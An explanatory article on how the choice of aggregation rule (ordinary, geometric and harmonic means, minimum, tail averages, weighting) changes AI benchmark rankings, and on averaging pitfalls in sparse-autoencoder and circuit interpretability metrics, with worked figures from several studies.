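Voorhees reported that the geometric mean looked promising as a way to emphasise weak topics while being more stable for a given number of topics. It became the track's main measure the following year. *Overview of the TREC 2005 Robust Retrieval Track* (Voorhees, 2006) explains that the organisers took 50 topics that had proved difficult on one document collection and ran them on another. The relative difficulty of the topics differed between the two collections, so the worst units in one test may be a poor guide to the worst units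 in the next.

A harmonic mean gives low scores still more influence. It is the number of units divided by the sum of $1/s_i$, so a score of 0.01 adds 100 to the sum and a score of 0.9 adds about 1.1. In the table below, a steady system scores 0.6 on all ten tasks, while an uneven one scores 0.9 on nine tasks and 0.01 on the tenth.

| Rule | Steady system | Uneven system | Uneven system, worst score doubled |
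|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 0.60 | 0.811 | 0.812 |
| Geometric mean | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The uneven system wins on only one of the four measures, the ordinary mean. Raising its worst score from 0.01 to 0.02 would also put it ahead by the geometric mean, although 0.02 is still close to complete failure. A score of zero would make the geometric mean zero and leave the harmonic mean undefined, so designers often set a minimum value, or floor, for each unit, and the choice of floor can greatly affect the result.

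### Ten tasks out of 498

SWE-fficiency, a benchmark in which coding agents try to make real software run faster, shows how much. A task's score $r_i$ is the agent's speedup divided by the speedup from an expert's solution, so 1 means that the agent matched the expert. The headline score is a harmonic mean over 498 tasks with a floor of 0.001:

$$H = \frac{498}{\sum_i 1/\max(r_i,\,0.001)}$$

A task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1 to the denominator of the harmonic mean, and a task at the floor adds 1,000. An agent that matched the expert on 497 of 498 tasks and hit the floor on the other would score 0.33 instead of 1.

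*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined eight public submissions. Across them, the ten worst tasks contributed between 58.5% and 82.8% of the harmonic mean's denominator, and the single worst task between 6.3% and 33.6%. In the submission that used Claude Opus 4.5, one task with a score of 0.00134 made up a third of the denominator. Matching the expert on that task alone would have raised the headline score from 0.225 to about 0.34. Beating the expert by any margin on a task where the submission had matched the expert would have added at most about 0.0001.

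SWE-fficiency's harmonic mean weights a failed patch by how much the expert sped up the program, not by how serious the failure is. The benchmark treats a failed or incorrect patch as no change to the program, so the patch adds 2 to the denominator if the expert doubled the program's speed, and 700 if the expert made it 700 times faster. A designer who wanted to stress harm would give the most weight to patches that break something important.

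When Chen and colleagues raised the floor to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2, six of the eight submissions changed rank and the order reversed in 8 of the 28 pairs. The Opus 4.5 submission fell from first to third, and the GPT-5 submission fell from second to fifth. Opus 4.6 rose from third to first. It had beaten the expert on 258 tasks, compared with 212 for Opus 4.5, but its worst results were worse than those of Opus 4.5. Chen and colleagues don't argue that 0.5 is the right floor, and they consider a heavy penalty for severe slowdowns reasonable.

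They also compared SWE-fficiency with GSO, a benchmark of the same skill that counts a task as solved only if the agent at least matches the expert. The two official rankings disagreed on the order of 9 of the 28 pairs of agents. Rescoring SWE-fficiency's results by GSO's rule reduced the disagreements to 6. The scoring rule therefore explains part of the difference, and the rest comes from the tasks and how the agents did on them.

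### Ranking by the weakest score

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, recommend using the minimum score by default where a failure on one quality spoils the rest. They imagine a model that scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.95 for fluency, 0.88 for coherence and 0.41 for factual accuracy. Its average of 0.79 suggests a competent system, but the high scores can't make up for the low one because a fluent, coherent falsehood is still false. They recommend other rules where the qualities are independent, such as performance in English and in Spanish. Above all, they want evaluators to state which rule they used.

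The minimum may still overstate performance when an answer needs all four qualities at once. If the four scores were independent probabilities of success, the chance of an answer having all four qualities would be their product, about 0.32. Without independence, that chance could be higher, but it could not exceed the minimum of 0.41, and it would reach 0.41 only if every answer that failed on another quality was also factually wrong.

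Gilda and Gilda re-ranked the models on two of Stanford's HELM leaderboards by their lowest score. On HELM Capabilities, which covers 22 models and five tests, the new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the usual ranking by average score (1 would mean an identical order). Four of the top five models stayed in the top five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 5th to 12th because it had scored 0.28 on Omni-MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

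On HELM Lite, with 54 models and ten tests, the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.89, but one model moved 21 places and the two top fives had no model in common. Two rankings can therefore be highly correlated across a whole leaderboard and still differ completely on which models are best, which is what most readers want to know.

The HELM Lite result is hard to interpret because its tests use different scales. The lowest scores among the top models come from a translation test that uses BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation. Good translations often get low BLEU scores because they can be worded differently from the reference, so a BLEU score of 0.26 isn't equivalent to 26% accuracy on an exam. If every model's lowest score comes from the same test, ranking by the minimum ranks them only on that test. The minimum makes more sense when a given score represents an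 equally serious failure on every test.

### The worst one, three and five tasks

A tail average, the mean over only the worst units, avoids relying on a single test. *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports several tail averages for Rt-LRM, a benchmark of 30 tasks covering truthfulness, safety and efficiency. The differences below are apparently between reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and the base models they were built from. Negative numbers mean the reasoning models did worse.

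| Area | All tasks | Worst five | Worst three | Worst one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (9 tasks) | −3.8 | −6.0 | −7.1 | −9.6 |
| Safety (10 tasks) | −2.9 | −6.5 | −8.2 | −11.3 |
| Efficiency (11 tasks) | −4.5 | −10.1 | −12.4 | −18.7 |

All the differences are negative, so the same group comes out ahead under every rule, but the choice of rule affects how large the problem seems. The safety difference is nearly four times as large on the worst task as on average. If the worst-five column averages the five largest gaps, those five tasks account for the whole decline in safety, and the reasoning models did about 0.7 points better on the other five. A developer who read only the average of −2.9 might look for a small general weakness when the problem lies in half of the tasks.

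### Rankings that hardly change

Other benchmarks give almost the same ranking under very different rules. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on long inputs. It takes a harmonic mean of three category scores so that a model can't do well overall by excelling in one category. Scores of 90, 90 and 30 have an ordinary mean of 70 and a harmonic mean of 54 (the paper misprints it as 50.6). Yet on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens (word fragments), ranking by the ordinary mean had a correlation of 0.995 with the original ranking, and ranking by the geometric mean had a correlation of 0.998. Ranking by the minimum score lowered the correlation to 0.945 and moved one model seven places.

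The harmonic mean has a much milder effect in ATLAS than in SWE-fficiency because ATLAS scores cover a narrower range. A category with a score of 30 adds three times as much to the denominator as one with a score of 90, whereas a task at SWE-fficiency's floor adds 1,000 times as much as one where the agent matches the expert. ATLAS also averages several kinds of task within each category before applying the harmonic mean, so a single very low result has less effect on the category score.

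Changing the weights on different input lengths also had little effect, with no model moving more than one place. But ATLAS estimates the area under a curve of scores against length, so the stretch from 512,000 to a million tokens is 64 times as wide as the stretch from 8,000 to 16,000. The alternative weights varied by a factor of eight at most, so this was a mild test that left most of that imbalance in place. Including longer inputs had a larger effect. When ATLAS extended its range from 128,000 to a million tokens, seven models moved by two or more places, and GPT-5.2 dropped from fourth to eighth.

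*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found similarly stable rankings among 13 models that used software tools to answer financial questions. The headline score is the plain mean of nine metrics. Leaving out any one metric, rebalancing the groups of metrics or taking the median reversed the order of at most one of the 78 pairs of models, and the top three models stayed the same.

None of those alternatives gives extra weight to low scores, but the published results also allow a ranking by each model's lowest metric score. GPT-5.4 then moves from third to first, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tie. The top three models stay the same, and no model moves more than two places. This is good evidence that the models have similar strengths and weaknesses, at least on these metrics. Nearly all of them score lowest on getting the final answer right or on using the data they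 retrieved.

A model's average score can mislead even when the ranking of models is stable. The smallest model, Qwen-3.5-9B, got perfect marks for avoiding duplicate calls and unnecessary steps because it made very few calls. It scored 0.109 for choosing the right tools. The two perfect marks account for more than half of its average of 0.412.

### Noise in small units

A rule that stresses the worst unit also stresses the measurement errors in that unit. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*. They tested four models on 253 exchanges between Japanese companies and investors. The models had to judge how firmly the company had committed itself or refused. Of the five labels, "strong refusal" applies to only two exchanges.

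A model's accuracy on that class can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and its standard error of about 0.35 is larger than the 0.30 difference between the models' worst-class scores. When Chang and colleagues ranked the models by worst-class accuracy alone, across several sets of instructions and settings, the overall leader came second, third or fourth depending on how they combined the results. They excluded the measure from their main ranking because a rule they had set in advance required at least 50 items in the class that determines the score, enough to keep the standard error at or below 0.07.

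Their rule is less strict about averages over classes. It accepts macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five classes, because the measure uses all 253 items. But a fifth of its weight still rests on the same two exchanges. In a simple average of the five class accuracies, getting one of those two exchanges right instead of wrong would move the headline score by ten points, as much as getting about 70 of the 139 exchanges in the largest class right instead of wrong.

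Even when every unit has a fair number of items, the worst measured score tends to be worse than the true worst score. Suppose a model fails on exactly 10% of requests in each of ten categories, and a tester tries 50 prompts in each. By chance, the worst of the ten measured failure rates will be about 17% on average. With 500 prompts per category, it will be about 12%. Dividing the same total number of prompts among more categories therefore tends to produce a higher worst failure rate, even if the model hasn't changed. Retesting the worst category with new prompts removes this bias.

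Uneven weights also make an average less precise. A common estimate of the effective number of units is $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, which equals $n$ when all $n$ weights are the same. In the Opus 4.5 submission to SWE-fficiency, one of the 498 tasks has 33.6% of the weight, so the effective number can't exceed nine. This estimate is rough because the weights in a harmonic mean change with the scores.

### When a new rule changes the order

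For weighted averages, a short calculation shows when a change of weights can reverse two systems. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the scores of systems A and B on unit $i$. The gap between their headline scores is

$$S_A - S_B = \sum_i w_i\,(a_i - b_i).$$

If A is better on every unit, every term with a positive weight is positive, so no choice of weights can put B ahead. New weights then change only the overall scores and the size of the gap. If each system is better on some units, some weights favour A and others favour B. Whether a particular change in weights reverses the ranking depends on how far it moves weight towards the units where the trailing system is stronger, and on how close the two overall scores were to begin with.

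Suppose system A fails on 1% of common requests and 50% of rare ones, while system B fails on 2% and 10%. If rare requests make up 1% of traffic, A's overall failure rate is 1.5% and B's is 2.1%. If common and rare requests are weighted equally, A's rate is 25.5% and B's is 6%. B has the lower rate once rare requests get more than about 2.4% of the weight. But if B failed on 60% of rare requests, A would have the lower rate under every weighting.

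The same guarantee holds for geometric means, harmonic means, tail averages and minimum scores, since improving one unit can never lower any of them, though the two systems might tie. METR's 50% horizon has no such guarantee. For Opus 4.6, passing more of the short tasks, with nothing else changed, shortened the horizon by a quarter.

A stable ranking is also of limited use for deciding whether a system is safe enough to release. That decision usually depends on a fixed threshold, and changing how scores are combined can move a model across it without changing any model's rank. In ATLAS's example, a model with scores of 90, 90 and 30 would pass a threshold of 60 by its ordinary mean but fail by its harmonic mean.

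## Interpretability: common features, rare features and worst inputs

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network, partly hoping to spot dangerous behaviour before it appears in an answer. They also publish headline scores, but these summarise results over pieces of a model, or over the inputs used to test an explanation of the model. The pieces that matter most for safety may be active very rarely.

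A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers called an *activation*. Single numbers in the list rarely have a clear meaning, apparently because the model packs in many more concepts than there are numbers. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a separate network that rewrites each activation $x$ as a sum of a few *features*, each of which ideally stands for one concept:

$$x \approx x_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

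Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly it fires, and the number of features $M$ is much larger than the number of entries in $x$. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, train SAEs to minimise

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises errors and the second discourages the SAE from using many features at once. Other designs drop the second term and simply keep the $k$ strongest features for each token.

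A feature's *activation frequency* is the share of tokens on which it fires. If an SAE has 16,384 features and uses 64 of them per token, the average frequency is 0.4%, but some features fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, and a feature for an obscure concept may fire on only one in millions of tokens.

### How features get their scores

Researchers use a language model to interpret features because there are thousands of them, too many to read through by hand. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard procedure, in which the language model reads texts on which a feature fires, writes a description, and then predicts from the description which new texts will make the feature fire. The feature's score is the share of correct predictions. The paper scores 1,000 features from each of 90 SAEs. An SAE's headline interpretability score is the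 plain average over its sampled features, so it uses uniform weighting.

Reconstruction error weights features very differently. Suppose the feature directions are at right angles to each other, and an SAE captures every feature perfectly except feature $i$, which it misses. Its average squared error is then

$$E\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 = p_i\, E[f_i^2 \mid f_i > 0],$$

which is the feature's activation frequency $p_i$ times its mean squared strength when it fires. A feature that fires on one token in a million counts a millionth as much as an equally strong feature that fires on every token. It would have to be a thousand times stronger to count the same.

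Suppose that 100 features in the SAE with 16,384 features each fire on 20% of tokens. They make up 0.6% of the features but 20 of the 64 that fire on a typical token, or 31%. If descriptions of these common features score 0.55 and all the others score 0.80, the average is 0.80 with features weighted equally and 0.72 with features weighted by how often they fire. If the common features score 0.95 instead, the equal-weight average is still 0.80, but the frequency-weighted average rises to 0.85. Someone who saw only the usual equal-weight average couldn't tell whether the most active features were the best understood or the worst.

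### Whether common features are easier to understand

*Interpretable Company Similarity with Sparse Autoencoders* (Molinari, Shao and colleagues, 2024) found higher interpretability scores for the most widely important features than for the average feature. The paper used SAE features from Llama 3.1 8B to group companies by the text of their annual reports. A feature was important to a group if setting it to zero greatly changed the measured distances between the group's companies. A language model described the features and predicted where they would fire. Its predictions were right 62% of the time for the average feature and 80% of the time for the 1% of features that were important to the largest number of groups. Random descriptions scored 51%, so the average feature was 11 points above chance and the widely important features were 29 points above. When the groups were formed a second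 way, the widely important features scored 77%.

This is weaker evidence about frequency than it looks. A feature that fired equally in every annual report would do little to tell companies apart, so importance to many groups isn't the same as frequency. Molinari and colleagues tested a sample of 1,000 features, and if they took the top 1% from that sample, the 80% figure is based on about ten features.

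*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. The SAE has only 2,048 features and lets up to 256 fire at each position in a protein, so an average feature can fire on as many as one position in eight. Jedryszek and Crook first compared features from a high-frequency band and found that almost none had a clear interpretation. They then sampled less common features, between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency, and 17 of the 141 they tested passed.

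In the test, a language model saw five fragments of protein, four of which made the feature fire, and had to pick the odd one out. A feature passed if the model was right at least half the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A pass rate of 12% is not high, and Jedryszek and Crook don't report how many common features passed, so the size of the difference is unknown. The test was also narrow. A simple rule that looked only at which amino acids the feature had fired on was right 36.3% of the time, slightly more often than the language model at 34.3%. A common feature that responds to something other than particular amino acids could easily fail.

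Common features in language models do seem to serve other functions. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, examined features that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, some promote words that begin with a particular letter, and some affect how spread out the model's predictions are. When Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by these features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, it learned hardly any features that fire this often. This suggests that the common features come from the model rather than from the SAE's training.

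Sun and colleagues describe a group of features that seem to follow whatever the current topic is, so the same feature may go with casinos in one text and healthcare in another. They used pairs of these features to steer a model's writing, then asked a language model which feature's example texts each result resembled. When the examples came from the same text, the answer was "unclear" at most 5% of the time for the pairs they list. When the examples came from other texts, it was "unclear" 53% to 80% of the time. A description based on examples from many different texts would probably score badly under the usual method, even if the feature worked perfectly.

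Weighting the scores by frequency would therefore give more influence to features that the scoring method may not be able to assess. Weighting them by usefulness has a different problem. Wang and colleagues compared each SAE's interpretability score with how well its features steered a model's output, and found a rank correlation of 0.298. This means that for two SAEs picked at random, the one with the higher interpretability score was also better for steering about 65% of the time. When they kept only the features that most changed the model's predictions, the correlation disappeared.

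### Texts on which a feature should fire but doesn't

A feature can fail to fire on many texts that fit its description, even when the description is accurate. The usual score barely tests for this, because its positive examples are texts on which the feature did fire. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, therefore measured *sensitivity*, the chance that a feature fires on texts similar to those known to activate it. They gave a language model 15 texts on which a feature fires, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts made the feature fire.

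They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features, trained on the model Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. An alarm built on one of those 23 would miss at least four in five of the generated texts it should catch.

With only ten texts per feature, chance affects these counts. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time if the ten texts were independent, so some of the 82 probably have a higher true sensitivity than their scores suggest. It would score 0.2 or less only about once in 600 tries, so chance is unlikely to explain many of the 23. Poor writing by the language model doesn't seem to explain them either. Human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real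 examples, compared with 83% of real examples.

One feature in the protein study has low sensitivity. It fires on a histidine within a particular three-part sequence found in certain enzymes, and in proteins that contain the sequence it fires on nothing else. But it fired on only nine of the 23 occurrences in the data.

Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in SAEs with a million. One known cause of missed texts is that a specific feature can fire in place of a general one. For example, a feature for mathematics can stop firing on algebra once algebra has its own feature. Adding features to capture rarer concepts may therefore make the existing features less reliable.

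These averages leave out most rare features. To be tested, a feature had to fire on at least 15 texts in a sample of two million tokens and keep firing when the researchers shortened the texts. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 features sampled from the largest SAE met both conditions. The other 79% had no weight in the results, and nobody knows whether the rarest features are more or less sensitive than the rest.

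### A third of the information missing from a score of 99.96%

In some models, the size of activations distorts the scores even more than their frequency does. A few entries of the activation become extremely large at a few tokens. These *massive activations* are often nearly the same whatever the text, and they help the model direct attention to particular tokens. Because reconstruction error squares each difference, an SAE can get an excellent score mostly by reproducing them.

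Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out how large the effect is. SAE researchers usually report the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{E\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{E\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. Massive activations can put most of the variance along a single direction, called the first principal component. If that direction has a share $w_1$ of the variance, the score splits into two parts:

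$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{first}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

The weights are again shares of a total, this time of variance. Suppose the first direction has 99.9% of the variance, and the SAE reproduces it perfectly but misses a third of the remaining variance. The total error is $0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{3}$, or about 0.033%, so the SAE explains 99.97% of the variance. The table shows how much variance an SAE with the same failure would explain in other models that Delisle and Tan measured.

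| Model | Share of variance in the first direction | Variance explained if an SAE misses a third of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, last layer | 11% | 70.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, middle layer | 70% | 90.0% |
| GPT-2, middle layer | 97% | 99.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, middle layer | 99.9% | 99.97% |

The bottom row is close to a real case. Delisle and Tan's own SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but failed to explain 33.0% of the variance outside the first direction. The error outside that direction was about 890 times the reported error.

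Rankings of individual features had a related problem. Researchers often measure a feature's importance by setting it to zero and seeing how much worse the language model's predictions become. Delisle and Tan trained the same SAE several times from different random starting points. In five of the models where one direction dominated, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

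Their explanation is that an SAE can build the dominant direction from many combinations of features. Each feature in a combination also points partly in other directions, and those parts cancel out. Removing one feature disrupts the cancellation and does a lot of damage, so the feature looks important even though another training run would have used a different combination.

The remedy is to subtract the dominant direction, train the SAE on what is left, and add the direction back before passing the reconstruction to the language model. For Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the unexplained variance outside the dominant direction by 33.9%, from 33.0% to about 21.8%. Total variance explained, the usual headline figure, would rise only from 99.963% to 99.976%, so someone comparing the two SAEs by that measure would have little reason to think one was much better.

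Delisle and Tan also tried weighting the directions more uniformly, by rescaling the activations so that every direction had roughly the same variance. This reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 39.4% but raised the total error to 2.4 times its usual value, so the rescaled SAE would look much worse by the standard score.

Many published SAEs don't have this problem. For OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs and two other collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the error outside the dominant direction was typically 2% to 5% higher than the total error, partly because some developers rescale activations before training. In a collection for Qwen models, this error was about 99 times higher than the total, but the developers had excluded extreme activations from training. When Delisle and Tan also excluded them from the test, removing about 0.8% of the activations at the layers they checked, the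 difference shrank to about 3%. Even with the dominant direction left out, a concept that appears once in a million tokens has hardly any weight in the remaining error.

### Training on the worst-reconstructed examples

The same imbalance affects what an SAE learns, because training minimises average loss. Muhamed and colleagues cite an earlier observation that an SAE might need a billion features to reliably capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. They tried to capture rare concepts by reweighting the loss instead of adding features.

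The method they used, *tilted risk minimisation*, doesn't need the group labels that Sagawa and colleagues relied on. It replaces the average loss over $N$ examples with

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $t$ is the *tilt*. As $t$ approaches 0 this becomes the ordinary mean, and as $t$ grows it approaches the largest single loss. Differentiating it shows how much each example influences the next training step:

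$$w_i = \frac{e^{\,t L_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,t L_j}}$$

Suppose 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5.

| Tilt | Merged loss | Influence of the one bad example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary mean) | 1.04 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.43 | 36% |
| 2 | 2.71 | 97% |
| Very large | 5.00 | 100% |

Muhamed and colleagues first tested a tilt of a billion, which in practice trains on the worst example in each batch. On a very small language model, this tilt lowered the largest error and the errors on rare tokens, while the average error rose slightly. They then fine-tuned existing SAEs on physics text and found that a larger tilt made the features cover more of the rare words.

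The tilted features fire on a broader range of texts, so they catch more examples of a rare concept but are less precise and give less exact control over it. If a concept appears in one token in a million and its feature also fires on 0.1% of other tokens, an alarm based on that feature will produce about a thousand false alarms for each real one. Descriptions of the broader features predicted their behaviour better, which Muhamed and colleagues attribute to the features being coarser. A better interpretability score may therefore come with vaguer features. Tilted training also takes more computation and can become numerically unstable.

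A tilt gives weight to high losses whatever their cause, so garbled text could get as much weight as a rare concept. A concept also has to be in the batch to get any weight, and one that appears once in a million tokens would be in only about one in 16,000 batches of 64 tokens. This is presumably why the choice of data mattered so much. Muhamed and colleagues started from a small set of physics text, searched a large general collection for similar passages, and trained on what they found. Concepts that are rare in general text are much more common in a selection like this, so even an ordinary average gives them more weight.

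They tested the data selection without any tilt on a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses. They wanted to remove the features that carried gender. Overall accuracy was 88.5% with a general SAE and 90.2% with a specialised one. For the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession, accuracy was 76.0% with the general SAE and 88.5% with the specialised one. Most of this advantage disappeared when they retrained the classifier after removing the features. Worst-group accuracy was then 89.0% with the general SAE and 89.5% with the specialised one.

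### Circuits on their worst inputs

Some interpretability work tries to explain how a network performs a whole task. A *circuit* is a set of the network's components and connections that researchers think carries out one task. They test this by disabling the rest of the network and checking whether the output stays the same, and they usually report the average result over many inputs.

In 2024, when most published circuits came from very small models, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso) examined the worst results of three circuits. The indirect object identification circuit should answer "Mary" when completing a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. The greater-than circuit completes a range of years with a later year. The docstring circuit names the next parameter in a program's documentation.

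They disabled the rest of the network by feeding it a *corrupted input*, a different sentence of the same type, and passing on those results in place of the real ones. They then compared the next-word probabilities $M(y)$ of the full model with the probabilities $C(y)$ of the circuit:

$$D = \sum_y M(y)\,\log\frac{M(y)}{C(y)}$$

This divergence is 0 when the two agree exactly. For each task they paired each of 1,000 real inputs with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, giving a million pairs. They also ran a milder test in which the corrupted sentence differed from the real one only in the names, parameters or final digits of the year.

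| Circuit | Corrupted inputs | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Mixed freely | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Indirect object | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Mixed freely | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Mixed freely | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The inputs on which the circuit fails look harmless. In the worst mixed pair for indirect objects, Sean gives a basketball to someone after going to the house with Tiffany. The full model's most likely answer is Tiffany, while the circuit's is "them". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the circuit often failed on romantic objects and suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Six of the ten worst mixed pairs do involve a kiss or a necklace, two of the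 dataset's eight objects, but the other four involve a basketball.

Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs share one corrupted input, a program with a parameter called "file", and the circuit tends to output "file" even though the uncorrupted program has no such parameter. The greater-than circuit did much better, and its most likely answer matched the full model's in all ten of its worst pairs. Those pairs combine a late year such as 1694, which leaves few possible answers, with a corrupted year ending in 01, which leaves nearly all of them.

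A reasonable objection to mixing the inputs freely is that the researchers who found these circuits used matched inputs, so they only set out to explain how the model picks the right name when the place and object stay fixed. Changing the place and object as well disrupts parts of the network that the circuit was never meant to cover. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that the published explanation of the indirect-object circuit doesn't depend on the place or object, and that completing the sentence doesn't require knowing either.

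The objection has some merit, because matching the inputs cuts the mean divergence for indirect objects from 5.15 to 0.59. The mixed figures also look odd. In two of the ten worst indirect-object pairs, the circuit's most likely answer is the correct name, yet the listed divergence is above 13. The most likely of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,000, so the divergence should be at most about 11 when the full model is almost certain of the name.

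The matched results are an even stronger reason to look at worst inputs than the mixed ones. For indirect objects, the worst divergence is 15 times the mean in matched pairs, but only about three times the mean in mixed pairs. In all ten of the worst matched pairs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list, the circuit wrongly repeats the name of the giver. Because 99% of matched pairs have a divergence of 2.49 or less, such failures are rare, and an average could easily hide them.

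The three circuits rank in the same order by mean score as by worst score, but the order depends on how the inputs are paired. The greater-than circuit always comes first, while the indirect-object circuit does worse than the docstring circuit on mixed inputs and better on matched ones.

### How many samples a percentile needs

A tester who reports the worst of a sample can't be sure that there isn't something worse outside it. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore worked out how to put an upper bound on a percentile. Write $p$ for the percentile as a fraction, so that 0.99 is the 99th, and let $\epsilon$ be a safety margin. The tester sorts $n$ independent results from best to worst and takes the one at position $r = \lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil$. That result is too low to be a valid bound only if at least $r$ of the samples fell below the true percentile. The chance that the bound holds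 is therefore

$$\Pr(\text{bound holds}) = \sum_{j=0}^{r-1} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}.$$

Solving for $n$ gives the sample sizes below.

| Percentile | Confidence | Margin $\epsilon$ | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 95% | 0.04 | 59 |
| 95th | 95% | 0.01 | 1,282 |
| 95th | 99% | 0.01 | 2,437 |
| 99th | 95% | 0.005 | 1,049 |
| 99th | 99% | 0.005 | 1,736 |
| 99.9th | 99.9% | 0.0005 | 31,236 |

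The first row is easy to check by hand. With 59 samples and a margin of 0.04, the bound is the worst result, and the chance that all 59 fall below the 95th percentile is $0.95^{59}$, or about 5%. The same calculation gives 299 samples for the 99th percentile, close to METR's figure of about 300 tasks, and about three million for a bound on the worst one in a million. The smaller samples give looser bounds because the worst result may be far above the percentile it bounds.

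This method cannot bound the true maximum at any sample size. A bound on the 99.9th percentile allows one input in a thousand to be arbitrarily bad, so it doesn't limit the harm if those inputs are the dangerous ones.

The samples also have to be independent. The million mixed pairs reuse the same 1,000 inputs on each side, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso count them as only 1,000 samples, though they consider this too cautious. That gives about 92% confidence for a bound on the 95th percentile with a margin of 0.01. They drew the million matched pairs independently, so they can be 95% confident that no more than about three pairs in a million would do worse than the worst they found. Even this bound applies only to sentences built from the same template and the same eight objects.

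### Later tests of circuits

More recent work has found that averaging causes problems even before evaluation, when researchers are searching for a circuit. Most search methods score each connection's importance on each example, average those scores, and keep the connections with the highest averages. A connection that matters on only 1% of the examples gets an average about a hundredth of its score on those examples, so it may be dropped.

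Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what this does to tasks that a model handles in more than one way. They measured *faithfulness*, where 1 means a circuit reproduces the full model's preference for the right answer and 0 means it does no better than a network with the circuit disabled. A circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box. A circuit for the box task scored 0.60 on that task and 0.12 on addition. When they mixed equal numbers of examples from both tasks, the standard method returned one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. This circuit was mostly a combination of two mechanisms, though its high faithfulness on both tasks made it look like a single one.

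They then compared variants of the same task, such as questions about the first box in a list and questions about the eighth. Of 136 pairs of variants, only 43 had circuits that each worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven neither did. On Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. If most of the test questions had been about the first few objects, the average would have hidden the low score. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the examples by which connections matter for them and looking for a separate circuit for each group.

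Average faithfulness can also favour the worse circuit when researchers have several to choose from. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of the same size found by the same method. In one set of comparisons where faithfulness ranked the worse circuit first, that circuit performed an average of 11.75 percentage points worse on new data than the alternative.

Part of the difference between average and worst results may be unavoidable. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) analyses networks that compute many simple functions of features packed into a limited number of dimensions. On a typical input, most functions have no active features, and these easy cases dominate the average. If $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, the share of wrong outputs shrinks to zero as long as the network's width grows faster than $k$. One standard design needs a width of at least the order of $k^2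 \log m$ to be right on every possible input. A network could therefore be wide enough to look nearly perfect on average but still fail on some combinations of features, and an attacker who knew how it stored its features could search for those combinations.

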